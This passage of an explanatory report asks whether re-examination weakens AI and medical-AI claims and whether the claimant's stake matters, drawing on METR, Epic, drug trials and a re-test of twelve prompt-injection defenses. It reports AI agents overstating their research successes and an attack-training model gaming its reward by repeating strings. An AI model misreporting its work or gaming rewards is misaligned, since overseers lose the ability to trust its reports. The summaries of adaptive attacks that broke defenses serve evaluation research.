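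The re-examinations did not overturn the narrow finding that, in mid-2025, reasoning models working alone in one pass couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of moves, even when given the method. But the river-crossing results for six or more pairs did not hold up, and neither did the broader reading that the collapse revealed a fundamental barrier to reasoning, since better-organized systems of similar models got past it within months. The models Apple tested are also far behind current ones.

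### Anthropic's August risk report

Companies also make "not yet" claims about their own systems. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version of the report, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic considered that more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

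METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic described the speedup as "less than two", while one of its own indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was consistent with that indicator, but it would lead readers to assume a lower speedup.

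METR separately estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's claim concerned only the speedup from AI, but other factors can also speed up progress. METR roughly judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still below Anthropic's factor of two.

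The uncertainty is large. According to Brinsa, METR's team said that a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised them, and one estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of difficulty among test tasks. METR member Ajeya Cotra took a firmer view than the review, concluding that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

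### Do headline results weaken on both sides?

Many of these re-examinations weakened the more striking claim, whichever side had made it. Inventors of jailbreaks claimed near-perfect success, Meta's testers found almost no ability to exploit a common flaw, and Apple's team found total collapse. Re-examination weakened all three results. Mu's study arguably weakened a re-examiner's result too, since it makes "a coin flip" a poor description of automated judges in general. Selection for striking results would produce this pattern, and researchers who have just obtained such a result have little reason to keep testing.

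Corrected answer keys don't fit the pattern of re-examinations weakening headline claims. A developer's headline claim is its model's score, and the corrections to FrontierMath raised scores. They did weaken the claim that the test was hard for AI, but choosing that as the headline after seeing scores rise would make the pattern impossible to refute. A simpler explanation is that wrong keys are mostly accidents, which nobody selected for being dramatic. The effect of correcting them depends on how often a model was right where the key was wrong, so strong models gain.

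Anthropic's August claim is a different kind of exception, because it was cautious and METR's review moved it toward a more dramatic one. PAIR and PAP are also exceptions, since these striking attacks held up under a stricter judge.

The pattern is therefore more plausible for results that someone singled out as remarkable, or that come from a test that stopped early, than for published figures in general. Even for those results, these cases can't show how common the pattern is, because they were not drawn from a fixed list of claims.

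## Does it matter who made the claim

Many people who publish claims about AI benefit from good results. A company can sell more of its product, and an inventor can get a paper published. The question is whether re-examination weakens claims by people with a stake more often, or by more, than claims by people without one, when the kind of claim and the test are the same.

### What a fair comparison needs

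Company and university claims should be compared within the same kind of claim, because the two groups tend to publish different things. Suppose that re-examination lowers every test score by 2 points and every defense's robustness by 40 points, whoever published them. If test scores make up 90 of 100 company claims and 30 of 100 university claims, and the rest are about defenses, the average fall is 5.8 points for companies and 28.6 for universities. The universities would look far less reliable, although the two groups did equally well on each kind of claim.

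Claimants with no stake in the result are also hard to find. The people who invent a method nearly always report the first performance figures for it, and academics have a stake too, because their careers depend on such figures. Most available comparisons are therefore between claimants with a commercial stake and claimants with a professional one.

When a company publishes scores for rivals' models beside its own, outsiders could re-run both sets to test whether its stake in the results matters. If it does, the scores for the company's own models should fall further than those for rivals' models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found 20 suitable sources, in which a developer reported results for both its own and other companies' models, but they rated how detailed the reports were, not whether the results held up.

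The comparison would also need many claims, because the gaps between developer and independent scores in Donahue's collection vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 210 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Donahue has 194 pairs, and every one starts from a developer's score, so there is no second group. Croce and Hein's 49 image classifiers are better suited to the question because they all faced the same four attacks, but Croce and Hein didn't sort them by employer.

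### Twelve language-model defenses by origin

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues re-tested in 2025 allow a rough version of this comparison.

| Who made the defense | Defense | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Meta | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Google | Model Armor | 90% |
| Protect AI | Protect AI detector | 90% |
| Meta with university researchers | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
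| Gray Swan with university and nonprofit researchers | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Universities | StruQ | 100% |
| Universities | RPO | 98% |
| Universities | MELON | 95% (76% if the attacker doesn't know the defense) |
| Universities | PIGuard | 71% |
| Universities | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Common prompting advice | Prompt sandwiching | 95% |

PIGuard, which came from universities, is the only defense that kept the strongest attack's success rate below 90%, but this is almost no evidence about universities in general. Leaving out prompt sandwiching, six defenses had a company behind them and five did not. If origin made no difference, the one defense that partly held would still be a university defense 5 times in 11. The difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if at least four of the five university defenses had held.

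When nearly all the defenses fail, who made them can't explain much about the results. The rates also come from different tests, and PIGuard is the only university defense that was given the same test on the same model as the four company products.

### Sponsorship in drug trials

Medical journals require researchers to name their funders, so there is much better evidence on sponsorship in medicine. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and others in 2017. The review covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64%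 of sponsored ones would.

The usual signs of a badly run trial don't explain the difference. Lundh and others found sponsored and independent studies about equally sound on most standard checks. Sponsored studies were better at *blinding* (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often.

A sponsor can influence a result without breaking any rule, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI researcher can do the same by comparing a new method with a badly tuned baseline. Favorable results in sponsored trials can also have an innocent explanation, since companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

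Even among industry-sponsored clinical trials, results favored the sponsor more often when industry was the only funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 sponsored trials and reports results favoring the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These were highly cited trials, though, and people may cite a trial because its result was positive.

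Both studies show that published results tend to favor the sponsor. This is a reason to expect larger revisions to sponsored results, but neither study measured those revisions or showed that later trials overturned sponsored results more often.

### Medical AI

Medical software is more relevant to the question because hospitals can test a vendor's accuracy figures on their own patients. Epic Systems, whose software stores more than 325 million patient records, sells several models that predict patient outcomes. The usual measure of such a model is the *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

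*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 outside studies of these models.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
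| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

All six figures fell, although three fell by 0.03 or less. The best-known failure is the model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and others tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they used, it caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

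Some of the other drops are less serious than they look. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, and ranking people is harder when they are all seriously ill. In the third study, which covered more than 215,000 older adults, the model scored 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89.

The table also doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from Epic's commercial stake and how much from the ordinary difficulty of moving a model to a new hospital. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and Patel and colleagues point out that such tools often do worse elsewhere. Isolating the effect of the stake would require testing university-built models in the same hospitals to see whether their performance fell less.

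Epic's second sepsis model is a counterexample. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems.

Epic had just as much to gain from the second model as from the first, but it changed the method. The first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Epic addressed that problem and others, and let each hospital tune the new model on its own past patients. All four health systems had tuned the model before the test, so the result may not apply to a hospital that doesn't.

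A model with an AUROC near 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The AUROC also depends on what counts as a prediction. In Michigan, it was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues evaluated the model once per hospital stay, but 0.75 when they tested whether each score, recalculated every 15 minutes, predicted sepsis within four hours. A vendor and a critic could therefore appear to disagree while both quoting correct figures.

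*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) is a rare example of a review that splits medical AI results by funding. It combines studies of software that looks for broken bones and compares *sensitivity*, the share of patients with fractures that the software catches, and *specificity*, the share of patients without fractures that it correctly clears.

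| Funding | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4 | 94% | 86% |
| Other or none | 11 | 89% | 90% |

In vendor-funded studies, the software found a larger share of fractures than in the other studies but also raised more false alarms, as it would if it flagged fractures more readily. Sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total in both groups. Husarek and colleagues warn that vendors' studies may overstate how well the products work. That's possible, but they didn't test the differences statistically, and the margins of error overlap.

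The studies also used different reference standards. Two of the independent studies checked the software against CT scans, which can reveal fractures that an ordinary X-ray misses, and found sensitivities of only 42% and 72%. None of the industry-funded studies used CT as the standard. The independent studies may therefore have found lower sensitivity partly because two of them used a stricter standard.

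*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a review of software for reading CT scans, rates four of the six industry-funded studies as having a high risk of bias, and none of the other 38. This appears to be clearer evidence against industry, but the result is partly circular if funding itself counted toward the rating, as it did in the 2024 review.

### Ties to industry

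Manufacturers are involved in much of the published evidence on medical AI. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers products for analyzing eye images, found that only 38% of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer. In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, the figure was 4 of 23. Stroke software is an exception. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* puts the independent share at 86%, but notes that the most favorable claims about the newest uses often came from manufacturers.

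Most work on conflicts of interest in AI research counts ties to industry, which shows that the ties exist but not that they bias results. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry. In 2024 the share was more than a third. They count any such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but say that having one doesn't mean acting on it.

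Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Between 15% and 20% of the papers with only academic authors thanked a company in their acknowledgments, which may indicate funding or a smaller contribution. The missing statements don't necessarily mean that anyone hid company ties, because readers could see these acknowledgments and papers usually list authors' employers.

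Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, came closer to measuring an effect on results. They compared the improvements claimed in 100 papers drawn at random from a major 2022 language-processing conference. Papers with an industry author reported relative gains more than twice as large as those in academic papers, but the two groups' gains were about equal when measured in points. The same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the earlier score is low. A five-point rise is a relative gain of 50% from a score of 10%, but only 7% from a score of 70%. The difference seems to come from industry papers working more on tasks with low earlier scores, rather than from exaggeration.

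The clearest overclaim in the sample came from academia. One paper's abstract claimed a record, although its scores were on average 18.8% worse than the previous best. Nobody re-ran the experiments in any of the 100 papers for this comparison, so it can't show whose gains were real.

Developers can also protect themselves by saying little, which leaves re-examiners no inflated figure to correct. Reuel and colleagues scored reports on social effects such as bias, privacy and energy use from 0 (nothing) to 3 (full detail). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because outside papers were included only if they tested one of these subjects, while developers' reports counted even if they mentioned none. Still, one developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about environmental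 impact.

### The re-examiners' own interests

Re-examiners also have a stake in the results. The 2025 re-test of twelve defenses had 14 authors, including six from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The defenses they broke included work by Microsoft and Meta, so a skeptic could suspect them of attacking competitors.

The results don't fit very well with the suspicion that re-testers favor their own side, because some of them broke defenses that they or their employer had built. Google sells Model Armor, and one of the re-testers, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped design StruQ. Outsiders can also check the attacks, because Nasr and colleagues published examples of the text that got past the defenses.

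A re-examiner's interests have more influence over what gets attacked and when the attack stops. None of the twelve defenses was made by OpenAI or Anthropic. The re-testers also left out CaMeL, which five of them had worked on, although there was a good technical reason.

The human attackers could win $8,000 for first place and $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, but nobody earned anything for showing that a defense held. Rewarding only successful attacks is a good way to find weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks fail.

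Researchers can also gain more attention from a refutation than from a confirmation, as Berinsky and colleagues' experiment with political scientists suggests. Some still publish both kinds of result. Andrew Wong, for example, led the 2021 study that found Epic's first sepsis model weak and the 2026 study that roughly confirmed Epic's figures for the second.

Evaluators who depend on a company for money or access have the opposite incentive. Some have published unwelcome findings anyway. Epoch reported a low score for OpenAI's o3 on a test that OpenAI had paid for, and METR criticized Anthropic's wording about its research speedup. But if an evaluator softened a finding to keep its access, outsiders would probably never know, so these cases can't show how often that happens.

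### AI agents as claimants

AI agents now report research results too, and they overstate them even though they have no salary or shares to protect. In the RECLAIM replication project, four agents reported 128 successes, and a separate check confirmed 73 of them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models had overstated their results when writing up their attempts to invent a training method.

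The closest thing an agent has to a stake may be the score its training rewards. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to attack the StruQ defense. The attack was supposed to make the defended model produce a particular term, and in one setup the attacking model could choose the term. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but showed nothing useful about the defense. The team caught the problem by reading the attacks, which is also the best way to check a similar claim made by people.

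### Better predictors than identity

The type of claim is a much better predictor of how much it will be revised than who made it. Epoch's run nearly matched Meta's science test score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the reported robustness of MetaSecAlign collapsed under an adaptive attack. Meta had a stake in both results, but only the robustness figure depended on how hard anyone had tried to break the system.

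The strength of the original test also matters. Of the image classifiers that Croce and Hein re-tested, the only one whose score did not fall was one its designers had attacked unusually hard. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Readers can check how thorough the original test was without knowing who paid for it.

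Who made the claim probably still has some effect. The drug trials make it unreasonable to assume otherwise, and companies choose which tests to publish and how to word the results. But nobody has measured this effect in AI while holding the kind of claim and the test constant. Existing comparisons, including Donahue's between US and Chinese developers, are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points.

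Who made a claim may have a larger effect on whether anyone can check it. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 44 papers with an industry author had no public code, compared with 3 of the 50 academic papers. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* covered 100 commercial products and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. A company's claim may therefore have gone unrevised because nobody has been able to test it.
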